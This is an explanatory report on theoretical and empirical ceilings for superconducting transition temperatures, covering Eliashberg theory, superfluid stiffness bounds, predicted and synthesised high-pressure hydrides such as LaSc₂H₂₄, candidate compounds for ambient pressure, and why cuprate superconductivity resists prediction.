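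An error in λ therefore does less harm for the candidates that matter most for room temperature than for some others. Their problem is more often stability. At very strong coupling, however, the plain formula becomes inaccurate because it leaves out the correction factors. For the hypothetical hydride Li₂AgH₆, with λ = 3.8 and ω_log = 338 K, it gives a critical temperature of 67 K, while solving the Eliashberg equations gives 109 K. A model trained on values from the plain formula would underestimate the critical temperatures of such compounds.

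### Why stiff lattices and strong coupling pull apart

The formula seems to offer an easy recipe, which is to raise both ω_log and λ. In a real crystal the two are linked. McMillan showed that in a solid made of one element

λ = η / (M⟨ω²⟩)

where M is the mass of the atom, ⟨ω²⟩ is the average squared phonon frequency, and η is an electronic quantity, N(0) times the average squared strength with which a moving atom scatters electrons. The product M⟨ω²⟩ is the stiffness of the springs between atoms. If stiffer springs double the frequency and η stays the same, λ falls to a quarter. A metal with ω_log = 300 K and λ = 2 has a calculated Tc of 43 K. Doubling the frequency to 600 K cuts λ to 0.5, and Tc drops to 7 K.

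Softening the lattice raises Tc only up to a limit. Allen and Dynes found that at very large λ, Tc approaches 0.18√(λ⟨ω²⟩). By McMillan's relation, this equals 0.18√(η/M), which does not depend on the phonon frequency. In the example above, the limit is about 78 K however soft the lattice becomes. A higher limit requires a larger η or lighter atoms, which is the basic argument for hydrogen. The relation is less simple in compounds, because each kind of atom contributes separately, but the trade-off remains.

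Real crystals usually become unstable before they reach this limit. The electrons that respond strongly to a moving atom also screen the forces that hold it in place, so stronger coupling lowers the phonon frequencies. If a frequency reaches zero, the atoms move to a new arrangement, often one with fewer electrons available for pairing. Pickett regards this lattice instability, which can set in at moderate coupling, as the main practical limit.

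Strong coupling can also trap the electrons. An electron that distorts the lattice enough has to drag the distortion with it, and physicists call the combination a polaron. Two polarons can bind into a bipolaron. Because bipolarons are pairs, they could in principle superconduct, but in the standard bipolaron model they are extremely heavy. The temperature at which they start to move in step is inversely proportional to their mass.

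### Ceilings on phonon pairing

Physicists have set the ceiling too low before. In 1972 Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson argued that no conventional superconductor could exceed about 25 K, but MgB₂ superconducts at up to 39 K. Flores-Livas and colleagues attribute the error to misconceptions about which materials are stable, and think the argument held the field back for decades. Moussa and Cohen (2006), in *Two Bounds on the Maximum Phonon-Mediated Superconducting Transition Temperature*, replaced the old limit with one bound from lattice stability and another from the total coupling available. McMillan's formula led to a second mistake. The critical temperature it predicts levels off at about 0.27 ω_log as λ grows, and some physicists took this as proof of a maximum near 40 K, but McMillan had fitted the formula only up to λ of about 1.

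In the Eliashberg equations themselves, Tc keeps rising with λ. They do give a strict inequality:

Tc < 0.1827 √(λ⟨ω²⟩)

C. R. Leavens stated this inequality in 1977, partly on numerical grounds, but it wasn't proved for every coupling strength until 2026. Kondratev posted a proof in September, and Rens (2026) gave an independent one in November in *Sharp bounds on the Eliashberg critical temperature*. Rens used Claude and GPT models extensively, including to explore proof strategies and draft proofs. Rens also checked the core of the argument in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics line by line. The inequality applies to the simplest form of the theory, in which the gap is the same in every direction and μ* is zero, though Rens also extends it to one way of including the repulsion.

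For a Tc of 295 K, the square root has to exceed about 1,615 K. With λ = 2, the root-mean-square frequency must be above 1,140 K. The high-pressure hydrides already meet this condition, so the condition narrows the search without ruling out room temperature. An older result cited by Pickett also favors high frequencies. It shows that extra coupling raises Tc most when it comes from vibrations near 2π times Tc, or about 1,850 K for room temperature.

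A much tighter limit follows if the Eliashberg equations stop working at strong coupling. Esterlis, Kivelson and Scalapino (2018), in *A bound on superconducting Tc's*, tested the equations against Monte Carlo simulations of the Holstein model, in which each electron couples only to a vibration on its own site. The equations matched the simulations very well up to λ of about 1. Beyond that, the simulated electrons began to form bipolarons and the equations failed. The simulations could not reach low enough temperatures to show Tc directly, but indirect evidence placed its maximum near the coupling where bipolarons began to form, at 0.08 times the original phonon frequency or 0.12 times the softened one. Esterlis and colleagues therefore proposed that Tc cannot exceed roughly a tenth of a material's characteristic phonon frequency.

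They compared the rule with measured materials, mostly using the Debye temperature, a standard measure of how stiff a lattice is. The ratio of Tc to this temperature is 0.07 for lead, 0.03 for niobium, 0.07 for niobium-germanium and about 0.09 for a barium potassium bismuth oxide. No material in their set exceeds 0.1. For MgB₂ the ratio is only 0.04, so the rule would allow perhaps twice its present Tc. *Introduction to High-Temperature Superconductivity for Solid State Chemists* (2026) applies the same rule to a typical Debye temperature of 400 K and gets a limit of 40 K, almost the same as the Tc of MgB₂. For diamond, which has a Debye temperature of 2,240 K, the limit would be 224 K.

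The rule is weaker than this agreement suggests. Semenok and colleagues point to a lanthanum-cerium hydride with a Tc of 190 K and a Debye temperature of 1,107 K, a ratio of 0.17, which breaks the rule. But for hydrogen sulfide, Esterlis and colleagues had used the highest calculated phonon frequency instead of a Debye temperature. By that measure, the lanthanum-cerium hydride has a ratio of 0.07 and obeys the rule. Because the result depends so much on the choice of frequency, the rule cannot fix the maximum Tc to within a factor of two. *Physics of Superconducting Transition Temperatures* (2019) also calls the bound approximate and says special circumstances could raise it. Pickett objects that moving one atom in a real metal changes the forces on many others, which the Holstein model leaves out.

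In theory, a different kind of coupling avoids the heavy bipolarons. *Bipolaronic High-Temperature Superconductivity from Phonon-Modulated Hopping* (Sous, 2026) reviews models in which a vibration changes how easily an electron hops between two atoms, instead of changing its energy on one atom. Exchanging a phonon then moves a pair of electrons to the next site together. In a one-dimensional version, the bipolaron's mass grows less than tenfold as λ rises to 2, while in the Holstein model it grows by several orders of magnitude. Simulations in two and three dimensions give a Tc well above a tenth of the phonon frequency. Long-range repulsion between the electrons lowers Tc but keeps it above that level. Sous conjectures that iron-based superconductors may have this kind of coupling. Nobody has yet used the mechanism to design a superconductor.

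Semenok and colleagues derive their own limit from the electrons' specific heat. Above a critical λ, this specific heat becomes negative in the theory, so electrons slightly hotter than the lattice would keep getting hotter. The critical λ is 3.69 if all phonons have the same frequency and somewhat higher for broader spectra, which fits the fact that no known metal has a λ much above 4. The corresponding limit on Tc is 0.32 times the highest phonon frequency. They lower this to 0.20 times for a fully stable metal, assuming that metals become only metastable at half the critical λ, which they infer from how hydrides decompose.

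By that limit, a stable room-temperature superconductor needs phonons of about 1,500 K or more. Semenok and colleagues conclude that only hydrogen compounds can qualify. This conclusion rests on experience. So far, only compressed hydrides have combined such high frequencies with a λ of 2 or more, while diamond, which also has high enough frequencies, has coupling that is too weak.

### What fundamental constants allow, and what 20,000 metals offer

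Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues give the most generous ceiling in *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (2024). They reason that a chemical bond can hardly be stronger than the energy that binds the electron in a hydrogen atom, 13.6 electronvolts (eV), and that no atom is lighter than hydrogen. The highest phonon frequency is then 13.6 eV times the square root of the electron-to-proton mass ratio, equivalent to 3,680 K. Taking Tc as 0.1 to 0.2 times this value gives 370 to 740 K. As a check, they fixed λ at 2 and numerically varied the shape of α²F(ω) to maximize Tc. The maximum, about 600 K, occurred with all the coupling at the highest allowed frequency.

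They call this an order-of-magnitude argument, and it describes a solid of pure metallic hydrogen, which does not exist at ambient pressure. It shows that the constants of nature don't rule out room-temperature superconductivity, but it doesn't show whether any compound comes close.

In *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) looked for the ceiling in calculations for more than 20,000 metals. Some of the hydrides have phonons up to 5,400 K, well above Trachenko's maximum, because they contain hydrogen molecules with very stiff internal bonds. But ω_log, which sets Tc, rarely exceeds 1,800 K. Five hypothetical compounds from the dataset show the problem. The last column gives the energy above the hull, which is how much less stable a compound is than the best mixture of competing phases.

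| Compound | ω_log | λ | Calculated Tc | Energy above the hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgTl₂H₂ | 141 K | 1.13 | 13 K | 0.12 eV per atom |
| NaNiH₃ | 1,090 K | 0.16 | 0 K | 0.01 eV per atom |
| BC₁₁ (boron-doped diamond) | 1,193 K | 0.55 | 24 K | 0.23 eV per atom |
| Al₂OsH₇ | 204 K | 3.18 | 100 K | 0.27 eV per atom |
| Li₂AgH₆ | 338 K | 3.78 | 109–132 K | 0.32 eV per atom |

AgTl₂H₂ has the fastest vibrations, but they barely affect the electrons. NaNiH₃ is stiff and nearly stable, but has almost no coupling between vibrations and electrons. The compounds with a high Tc get it from strong coupling at modest frequencies, and they are far from stable. Thermal energy at room temperature is only about 0.025 eV, so 0.32 eV per atom is a large excess.

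Gao and colleagues calculate that the formula would give 260 K for a material that combined the best ω_log, 1,800 K, with λ = 2. The strong-coupling factor would raise that to about 290 K, practically room temperature. No compound in the dataset comes near this combination, so they put the practical limit at 100 to 120 K and call room-temperature conventional superconductivity at ambient pressure "extremely unlikely".

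That is the best-supported ceiling for phonon pairing at ambient pressure, but it comes from a sample of 20,000 compounds rather than a physical law, so there could be exceptions. The calculations also assumed that the superconducting gap is the same in all directions, which underestimates the Tc of MgB₂, the current conventional record holder, by almost half. Even so, to reach room temperature, an unseen compound would have to beat the best of the 20,000 by more than a factor of two and be much more stable. A machine-learning search that reached the practical limit would triple the conventional record but still fall about 175 K short of room temperature.

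### Superfluid stiffness

None of these ceilings applies to unconventional superconductors such as Hg-1223, which superconducts up to 151 K, above Gao's practical limit. A different bound, based on phase stiffness (how strongly the electron pairs hold a common phase), applies in principle to any pairing mechanism.

Each Cooper pair behaves as a wave, and a current flows without resistance only if the waves keep the same phase across the sample. Superfluid stiffness is the energy needed to make their phases differ. Experimenters obtain it from the penetration depth, the distance that a magnetic field reaches into the superconductor. A shorter depth means a higher stiffness. If the stiffness is low, heat can scramble the phases and destroy superconductivity while the electrons are still paired.

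In 1995 Victor Emery and Steven Kivelson turned this into a limit, which Esterlis and colleagues write as

k_B Tc ≤ 2.2 × ħ²ρ_s a / (2m*)

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, ρ_s is the superfluid density at zero temperature, m* is the effective mass of the carriers, and a is the spacing between layers, or a length related to the pair size in a material without layers. Most superconductors are far below this limit. The cuprates come within a factor of two or three of it, so a stronger pairing force alone might do little to raise their Tc. Phase scrambling hardly matters in the hydrides. Pickett puts their stiffness at 1,000 to 10,000 times Tc. The penetration depths he quotes suggest something closer to 100 times, but even that is large enough to keep phase scrambling from limiting Tc.

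In 2019, Tamaghna Hazra, Nishchhal Verma and Mohit Randeria derived a rigorous upper limit on the stiffness from the optical conductivity (a measure of how a material's electrons respond to light) added up over all frequencies. In two dimensions, the stiffness just below Tc determines Tc, so this limit also caps Tc. For a single simple band, Tc cannot exceed an eighth of the Fermi energy expressed as a temperature. In a real solid, the sum includes electrons in every band. The bound still holds, but it is often several electronvolts, or tens of thousands of kelvin, which is too high to be useful.

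In *Heuristic bounds on superconductivity and how to exceed them*, Hofmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) constructed models that break the simpler versions of these rules by an arbitrarily large factor. One model contains two kinds of preformed pairs, some mobile and some stuck in place. As the material cools, more pairs become stuck, so the stiffness can be far lower at zero temperature than at Tc. A limit on Tc estimated from a low-temperature measurement would then be much too low. Kivelson, who helped propose the original bounds, co-wrote the paper.

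Hofmann and colleagues use another model to challenge the phonon-frequency rule. It spreads the coupling over N electronic bands and N² vibrations, which prevents the usual instabilities, and Tc then grows without limit as N increases. They admit that it is hard to think of a material in which more than a few vibrations couple about equally strongly. Semenok and colleagues add that their own limit would still apply with extra vibrations, because the specific heat depends only on the total spectrum.

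There is no proven maximum for unconventional superconductors either, but *Intrinsic constraint on Tc for unconventional superconductivity* (2024) argues that room-temperature superconductivity at ambient pressure is unlikely for any single pairing mechanism within current theory. In its models, Tc is highest relative to pairing strength when electrons hop between atoms more easily than they seem to at ambient pressure. This result covers only the models studied so far, and it is less secure than the limit for phonons because there is no agreed theory of these materials to test it against.

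### Flat bands and quantum geometry

In a flat band, an electron has the same energy at every momentum. Many states therefore share one energy, which strongly favours pairing. In BCS theory, Tc is exponentially small when the attraction is weak, but in a flat band it can grow in direct proportion to the attraction. But an electron in a flat band also has zero velocity and an infinite effective mass, m*. The usual expression for stiffness then gives zero, so the pairs should be unable to carry a current.

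Quantum geometry can provide stiffness even when single electrons cannot move. An electron can be stuck even though its wave function spreads over several neighbouring sites, because the different routes it could take cancel one another. If the wave functions on neighbouring sites overlap, an attraction between electrons can still move a pair from one site to the next. The quantum metric, which measures how quickly the wave function changes with momentum, sets the minimum overlap. The stiffness then comes entirely from the attraction and the shape of the wave functions.

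Hofmann and colleagues work this out for a square lattice with two perfectly flat bands. In their model, U is the attraction between electrons on the same site, and ζ controls how far the wave functions spread. At ζ = 0 the pairs form but cannot move, so the stiffness is zero. For small ζ, and with little repulsion between neighbouring sites, pairs hop with an energy of about ζ²U/4. The model superconducts even though the band's Fermi energy is zero, which a bound tying Tc to the Fermi energy would rule out.

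With U = 1 eV and ζ = 0.3, the hopping energy corresponds to about 260 K, not far below room temperature. But the model assumes that electrons attract each other, whereas two electrons on the same atom normally repel each other, often by several electronvolts. A designer would have to find a flat band at the Fermi energy, widely spread wave functions and a strong attraction in one stable compound. Flat bands also favour magnetism and other kinds of order that compete with superconductivity. Twisted graphene, the best-known superconductor with nearly flat bands, has a Tc of only a few kelvin, partly because its electrons spread over repeating units of thousands of atoms and so interact weakly.

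## How were the high-pressure hydrides predicted, and could one work at ordinary pressure?

The high-pressure hydrides are the best evidence that theorists can predict a superconductor before anyone makes it. The idea behind them dates from 1968, when Neil Ashcroft argued that hydrogen compressed into a metal should superconduct at a high temperature. Hydrogen atoms vibrate fast because they are the lightest. They also have no inner electrons to screen the nucleus, so their vibrations should scatter conduction electrons strongly. The obstacle is pressure. *Synthesis of molecular metallic barium superhydride* cites models in which hydrogen becomes an atomic metal above 500 GPa, and notes that experiments with four electrodes are already difficult above 200 GPa.

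In 2004 Ashcroft proposed chemical precompression as a way round this. In a hydrogen-rich compound, the other atoms hold the hydrogen atoms close together, so the diamonds don't have to press as hard. The other atoms also supply electrons. In a hydrogen molecule, two electrons fill a bonding state that holds the atoms together, so any extra electrons have to enter an antibonding state, which pushes the atoms apart. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure* that filling antibonding states puts hydrogen's own electrons at the Fermi energy, where they can pair.

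Ashcroft's argument did not show which compounds to make. Song and colleagues write that this kept progress slow for decades, until theorists learned to predict crystal structures by computer.

### How a structure search works

At low temperature, the most stable arrangement of atoms at pressure P is the one with the lowest enthalpy:

H = E + PV

Here E is the energy from DFT and V is the volume. A pressure of 160 GPa equals one electronvolt (eV) per cubic ångström, so at that pressure the PV term is 1 eV per atom lower for a structure that takes up one cubic ångström less per atom. Competing structures often differ in energy by less than 0.1 eV per atom, so a compound that would decompose at ambient pressure can be the most stable one in a diamond anvil cell.

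Theorists start a search by choosing the elements, their ratio and a pressure. A program then places atoms at random in a repeating unit, rejects arrangements with atoms too close together, and uses DFT to shift the atoms in the rest until the forces on them vanish. Most trials end in a poor arrangement, so the program runs hundreds or thousands and keeps the best results. CALYPSO, the program used for the La-Sc-H prediction described below, also uses the best structures so far to guide the next batch. Theorists repeat the search for other ratios of the same elements to check that the compound would not break up into a mixture of other compounds or the pure elements. They then calculate phonons, λ and Tc for the few structures that pass this check.

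DFT takes up most of the computing time in the search itself, but machine-learned interatomic potentials can now do much of that work. These models are trained on DFT energies and forces for a sample of atomic arrangements. They estimate the energy and forces for a new arrangement, often thousands of times faster than DFT, and researchers then check the most promising structures with DFT. The speedup helps most with compounds of three or more elements, which have far more possible ratios and arrangements. The potentials don't give electronic bands, so calculating λ and Tc still requires DFT or a separate model. The searches that found H₃S and LaH₁₀ used DFT throughout.

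### H₃S and LaH₁₀

The first success involved some luck. In 2014, a calculation suggested that hydrogen sulfide, H₂S, would superconduct at about 80 K under pressure. When Mikhail Eremets's group in Mainz, Germany, tested it, they found a transition at 190 K, because some of the H₂S had turned into H₃S. Weeks earlier, another group of theorists had published a prediction of about 205 K for H₃S. In 2015, the Mainz group reported 203 K at about 150 GPa. *Superconductor discovery in the emerging paradigm of Materials Informatics* (2025) reports that the measured crystal structure matched the predicted one, that the evidence includes magnetic measurements, and that the superconductivity has been replicated.

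LaH₁₀ is a clearer example of a hydride that was predicted before it was made. In 2012 theorists proposed a calcium hydride, CaH₆, in which hydrogen atoms form a cage around each calcium atom. In 2017 two groups predicted a similar structure for LaH₁₀, with 32 hydrogen atoms around each lanthanum atom. Experimenters made it soon afterwards, and by 2019 two teams had reported superconductivity at 250 K and 260 K. Experimenters took a decade to make CaH₆, which superconducted at up to 215 K at a pressure of 172 GPa.

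Other predictions have yet to come true. *High-temperature superconductivity on the verge of a structural instability in lanthanum superhydride* cites a predicted Tc of 305 to 326 K for YH₁₀, but the best established yttrium hydride superconductor is YH₉, with a Tc of 243 K.

### The La-Sc-H experiment

Yanming Ma's group at Jilin University in China predicted LaSc₂H₂₄ in 2024, before trying to make it. In the predicted structure, each lanthanum atom sits in a cage of 30 hydrogen atoms and each scandium atom in a cage of 24. The group calculated a Tc of up to 316 K, or 296 K at 250 GPa when it treated the hydrogen atoms' large vibrations more realistically. A later calculation, *Isotropic Superconductivity in Room-temperature Superconductor LaSc2H24* (2026), attributes the compound's advantage over LaH₁₀ to scandium, which merges two superconducting gaps into one.

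Song and colleagues placed a thin foil of lanthanum-scandium alloy between layers of ammonia borane, which releases hydrogen when heated by a laser. Calculations had predicted that the compound would be stable above 167 GPa, so they started below 200 GPa. The transitions were around 250 K, no better than in LaH₁₀, and about ten attempts between 200 and 250 GPa brought no improvement. The higher Tc appeared only when they raised the synthesis pressure to 250–260 GPa. Guangtao Liu, one of the team, says in Physics World's *Ternary hydride shows signs of room-temperature superconductivity at high pressures* that most of the experiments failed and that the group damaged at least 70 pairs of diamonds.

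Four cells gave these results:

| Cell | Pressure | Onset of transition | Zero resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 245 GPa | 295 K | not reported |
| 3 | 253 GPa | 283 K | not reported |
| 4 | 260 GPa | 298 K | yes |
| 5 | 262 GPa | 295 K | yes |

Across all measurements from 195 to 266 GPa, the onset temperature ranged from 271 to 298 K. The two lowest values came from the first measurements of cells 4 and 5 after synthesis. Song and colleagues suggest that differences in hydrogen content and uneven pressure explain the variation between cells. They count thirteen reproducible runs, but the evidence for zero resistance near room temperature comes from two cells.

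A magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered the transition temperature in cell 4 from 296 K to 285 K at 219 GPa, and fields had a similar effect in other samples. X-ray diffraction showed the metal atoms in their predicted positions. It cannot locate the hydrogen atoms, so the group estimated their number from the crystal's volume and got 24.3 per formula unit, close to the predicted 24.

The main missing evidence is the Meissner effect, a superconductor's expulsion of magnetic fields. The group has not measured it, and the signal from such small samples would be very weak. The group also has not replaced the hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. That replacement should lower Tc if phonons pair the electrons. Sven Friedemann of the University of Bristol, who was not involved, told Physics World that the results strongly suggest superconductivity, but that the X-ray data leave some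 doubt about whether LaSc₂H₂₄ is the phase responsible.

No other group appears to have published a reproduction as of December 2026. The closest result is from another team, which reported a resistance drop at 274 K and about 190 GPa in a lanthanum-scandium hydride with a different structure.

Some physicists doubt the resistance measurements themselves. *Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a non-superconducting mixture of a metal and an insulator whose measured resistance dropped sharply to zero, starting at 72 K. As the sample cooled, part of it became so insulating that it cut a voltage contact off from the current, and the instrument read zero. This happened in 3% of the samples. Hydride samples are also mixtures, and Yuan and colleagues point out that the resistance of the La-Sc-H samples above the transition varies from 0.05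 to 200 ohms, far more than differences in size could explain. At 195 GPa, Song and colleagues measured a negative resistance, which they attribute to a circuit fault as the sample began to decompose.

This objection matters most for claims that rest on resistance alone and is less convincing for the hydrides as a family. A magnetic field raised the transition temperature in some samples with false transitions and lowered it in others, but it consistently lowered Tc in the La-Sc-H samples. Song and colleagues also checked that all four electrodes still conducted. In CeH₉, a cerium hydride, another group used quantum sensors inside the diamond to detect the Meissner effect, which a faulty contact cannot imitate. LaSc₂H₂₄ is probably a superconductor, but the evidence for it is weaker than for H₃S or LaH₁₀.

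### What the calculations missed in CeH₉

CeH₉ forms at only 80 to 100 GPa, and its measured Tc is 90 to 110 K. Standard calculations had given values from 26 to 74 K. King's College London's *New method for predicting high-temperature superconducting materials* (2026) attributes the gap to the strong repulsion between some of cerium's electrons, which those calculations left out.

Cerium's 4f electrons stay close to the nucleus, and DFT describes their repulsion poorly. In *Impact of electronic correlations on the superconductivity of high-pressure CeH9*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore combined DFT with dynamical mean-field theory. This method calculates in detail how the 4f electrons on one cerium atom interact, and treats the rest of the crystal as a bath that exchanges electrons with that atom. The correction raised the density of states at the Fermi energy by 26% and softened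 the hydrogen vibrations. The electron-phonon coupling λ rose from 0.70 to 0.97, and the calculated Tc rose from 47 K to 96 K. Most of this increase came from correcting the electrons, which alone gave a Tc of 87 K. Correcting only the vibrations gave 53 K.

King's College London says the new theory matches experiment to within 1%, but this compares a calculation at 200 GPa with a measurement of 95 K at 150 GPa. In an earlier DFT study, the calculated Tc fell from 49 K at 150 GPa to 31 K at 200 GPa. If the corrected Tc varies with pressure in a similar way, the new theory would give a Tc well above the measured 95 K at 150 GPa. The correction also came after the measurement, so it has yet to be tested as a prediction.

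The predicted Tc also depends on the formula used. From the same DFT results, Chen and colleagues got 30 K with the Allen-Dynes formula, 37 K with the Eliashberg equations for a uniform gap, and 47 K with a gap that varies with direction. A predicted Tc can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even when the crystal structure is right, and a search that relies on the method needing the least computation could miss a good compound. Jan Tomczak of King's suggests using the new method to generate training data for machine-learning models. The problem should be smaller in compounds without partly filled f shells, which include most of the candidates for ambient pressure.

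### Candidates for ambient pressure

The most studied candidates have the formula X₂MH₆. Six hydrogen atoms surround each atom of a transition metal M, such as iridium. Atoms of a lighter metal X, such as magnesium or lithium, fill the gaps between these MH₆ groups.

| Compound | Predicted Tc | Made by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Mg₂IrH₆ | 65–170 K | no |
| Mg₂RhH₆ | 45–60 K | yes, but only above 30 GPa |
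| Li₂AuH₆ | 80–140 K, later 22 K | no |
| Li₂AgH₆ | 80–120 K | no |

*Feasible route to high-temperature ambient-pressure hydride superconductivity* (2023) found Mg₂IrH₆ in a random structure search at 1 GPa and predicted a Tc of about 160 K. A second group used machine learning to speed up a screen of Mg₂XH₆ compounds, where X is rhodium, iridium, palladium or platinum, and predicted only 45 to 80 K. A third group screened many more combinations of metals and found other compounds with a predicted Tc above 50 K. According to *Synthesis of Mg2IrH5* (2024), the estimates for Mg₂IrH₆ depend on computational details, and the groups also disagree about whether it is stable at ambient pressure or slightly metastable. The Tc estimates probably vary partly because the density of states has a sharp peak near the Fermi energy, so a small error in the peak's position changes N(0), and therefore λ,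 a lot.

InvDesFlow, an AI search engine that combines a generative model with neural networks that screen its output, led to Li₂AuH₆. *High-temperature superconductivity in Li2AuH6 mediated by strong electron-phonon coupling under ambient pressure* (Ouyang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a Tc of about 140 K, calculated with DFT and the Eliashberg equations. The paper proposes making Li₂AuH₆ from lithium hydride and gold, and calculates that the products would be only 0.038 eV per atom higher in energy than the starting materials. But that average includes the atoms of a stable by-product, LiAu. Assigning the whole excess to Li₂AuH₆ gives about 0.072 eV per atom.

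A more serious problem is that the hydrogen may not stay in place. The earlier studies had found Li₂AuH₆ and Li₂AgH₆ dynamically stable, but that test covers only small displacements of the atoms. *Kinetic instability and superconductivity in Li2AuH6 and Li2AgH6 at ambient pressure* (Ding, Chen and Shi, 2026) simulated how the atoms would move at 80 K, including the quantum motion that is large in hydrogen. Li₂AgH₆ collapsed. In Li₂AuH₆ the metal atoms stayed in place, but the hydrogen atoms began to move away from their sites and about 24% of them paired up into molecules. This removed most of the hydrogen states at the Fermi energy, which lowered λ to 0.84, from earlier estimates of 2.1 to 2.8, and the predicted Tc to 22 K.

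When Ding and colleagues treated the atoms as classical particles, Li₂AuH₆ looked stable, so a check that used less computation would have missed the problem. Their main simulation covered 243 atoms for only six trillionths of a second, because it ran DFT at every step. With machine-learned potentials, such tests could run longer and cover many more candidates.

### Attempts to make them

Chemists have made compounds with one hydrogen atom fewer and one more per formula unit than Mg₂IrH₆. Mg₂IrH₅ is an insulator that survives at ambient pressure. Sinha, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *High-pressure stabilization of Mg2IrH7*, heated it with extra hydrogen near 40 GPa and got Mg₂IrH₇, also an insulator. They hoped that it might lose one hydrogen atom and become Mg₂IrH₆ as they released the pressure. Instead, it turned directly back into Mg₂IrH₅ at about 20 GPa, and resistance measurements showed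 no metallic stage in between.

Wu and colleagues had more success with rhodium. They first made Mg₂RhH₅, then heated it with a hydrogen source at 30 to 74 GPa. The crystal expanded by about as much as one extra hydrogen atom should cause, and the product superconducted at 18 to 29 K. They had calculated about 60 K, and they attribute the difference to uneven samples and differences between computational methods. They could not measure the Meissner effect. Theory had also suggested that Mg₂RhH₆ might survive at ambient pressure, because it was only about 0.03 eV per atom above the hull. It decomposed below 30 GPa, which shows that a small energy above the hull does not guarantee that a compound will survive.

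### Why stability and a high Tc conflict

The compounds with five and seven hydrogen atoms form more easily than Mg₂IrH₆ because of their electron counts. Transition-metal compounds of this kind tend to be stable with 18 valence electrons around the metal atom. Mg₂IrH₅ has 18, but Mg₂IrH₆ has 19, and the extra electron occupies an antibonding state, which weakens the bonds between iridium and hydrogen. That electron also makes the compound a metal and provides the states at the Fermi energy that it needs to superconduct. In Mg₂IrH₇, the seventh hydrogen atom takes the extra electron and becomes a negative ion, so the compound is stable but is an insulator and does not superconduct.

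The same conflict appears across the hydrides. At ambient pressure, hydrogen lowers its energy by forming molecules or negative ions, and neither leaves many of its electrons at the Fermi energy. High pressure favours denser structures in which they can stay there. Ding and colleagues note that among the proposed ambient-pressure hydrides, those with a higher predicted Tc tend to be less stable. Measured values show a similar pattern:

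| Hydride | Measured Tc | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| LaSc₂H₂₄ | 298 K | 260 GPa |
| LaH₁₀ | 252 K | 170 GPa |
| Lanthanum-cerium hydride | 176 K | about 100 GPa |
| LaBeH₈ | 110 K | 80 GPa |
| Mg₂RhH₆ | 29 K | 53 GPa |
| Mg₄Pt₃H₆ | about 3 K | ambient |

Theorists predicted the last compound before experimenters made it, so structure search can find a hydride that superconducts at ambient pressure, although this one's Tc is too low to be useful.

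The conflict is a strong tendency, but a metastable compound could escape it if something stopped its atoms from rearranging. Sinha and colleagues suggest trapping Mg₂IrH₆ by firing hydrogen into Mg₂IrH₅, by electrochemistry, or by changing the pressure and temperature quickly. Even at 65 K, the lowest predicted transition temperature, Mg₂IrH₆ would beat MgB₂ and set a record for conventional superconductors at ambient pressure. At the highest, 170 K, it would also beat the cuprates but still fall 125 K short of room temperature.

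## Why is there no predictive theory of unconventional superconductors?

For the hydrides, theorists started with a list of elements and predicted a Tc that experimenters could check, but nobody can do this for a cuprate. *Ab initio quantum many-body description of superconducting trends in the cuprates* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) says that the lack of a predictive link between a material's structure and its Tc has held back the search for better superconductors.

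The phonon calculation works because atoms are heavy and move slowly compared with electrons. Phonon energies are typically around a hundredth of electron energies, so theorists can drop most corrections of that size and still get a reasonable Tc. In the cuprates, the attraction that pairs the electrons probably comes from the electrons themselves. No quantity is obviously small, so theorists can't tell in advance which corrections are safe to drop.

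### What is known about the cuprates

Every cuprate contains flat planes of copper and oxygen, with two oxygen atoms for each copper atom (CuO₂). The copper atoms form a square grid, with an oxygen atom between each pair of neighbours. Layers of other elements separate the planes and control how many electrons the planes hold.

An undoped cuprate is an insulator, although simple band theory predicts a metal. The theory predicts this because each copper atom has one electron that could in principle hop to the next atom. In the real material, each electron stays on its own atom because two electrons on the same atom would repel each other strongly. The spins of neighbouring electrons point in opposite directions, a pattern called antiferromagnetism.

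Chemists dope the planes by adding oxygen or replacing atoms in the separating layers. In most cuprates this removes electrons and leaves mobile gaps called holes. Superconductivity appears above about 5 holes per 100 copper atoms, by which point long-range magnetic order has usually disappeared. Tc generally peaks at a doping of 10 to 15% and then falls. Tc also depends on the number of neighbouring CuO₂ planes. Cui and colleagues give Tc values of 97, 127 and 133 K for the mercury cuprates with one, two and three planes.

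The electron pairs in the cuprates have an unusual shape, known as d-wave. In most conventional superconductors, the gap has the same sign in every direction. In the cuprates, it is largest along the copper-oxygen bonds, falls to zero along the diagonals between them, and has opposite signs along the two bond directions. The electrons in a d-wave pair avoid being on the same atom, where their repulsion would be strongest. Experiments in the 1990s detected the sign change directly, and few physicists now dispute it.

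Two other states appear in the same range of doping. In the pseudogap state, some electron states near the Fermi energy are already missing well above Tc, as if a gap had partly opened, but the material still has resistance. In the stripe state, the holes gather in lines with antiferromagnetic regions between them. Stripes are strongest near a doping of one hole per eight copper atoms, where some cuprates have an unusually low Tc.

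### What binds the pairs?

The most widely held proposal is that spin fluctuations, rather than phonons, pair the electrons. Doping destroys the long-range antiferromagnetic order, but short-lived magnetic patches survive. One electron disturbs the spins around it, and a second electron responds to the disturbance. The resulting force is mostly repulsive, but it can still bind electrons into pairs if the superconducting gap changes sign. Theorists used this idea to predict d-wave pairing before experiments confirmed it.

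*A Common Thread* (2012), a review by Douglas Scalapino, extends the argument to the iron-based and heavy-fermion superconductors. In all of these families, superconductivity occurs close to antiferromagnetism, and the same electrons take part in both. Neutron experiments also find a magnetic resonance that appears in the superconducting state. This is good evidence that magnetism and pairing are connected, but not proof that one causes the other. The usual calculations treat the repulsion between electrons as fairly weak, but in an undoped cuprate it is strong enough to make the material an insulator.

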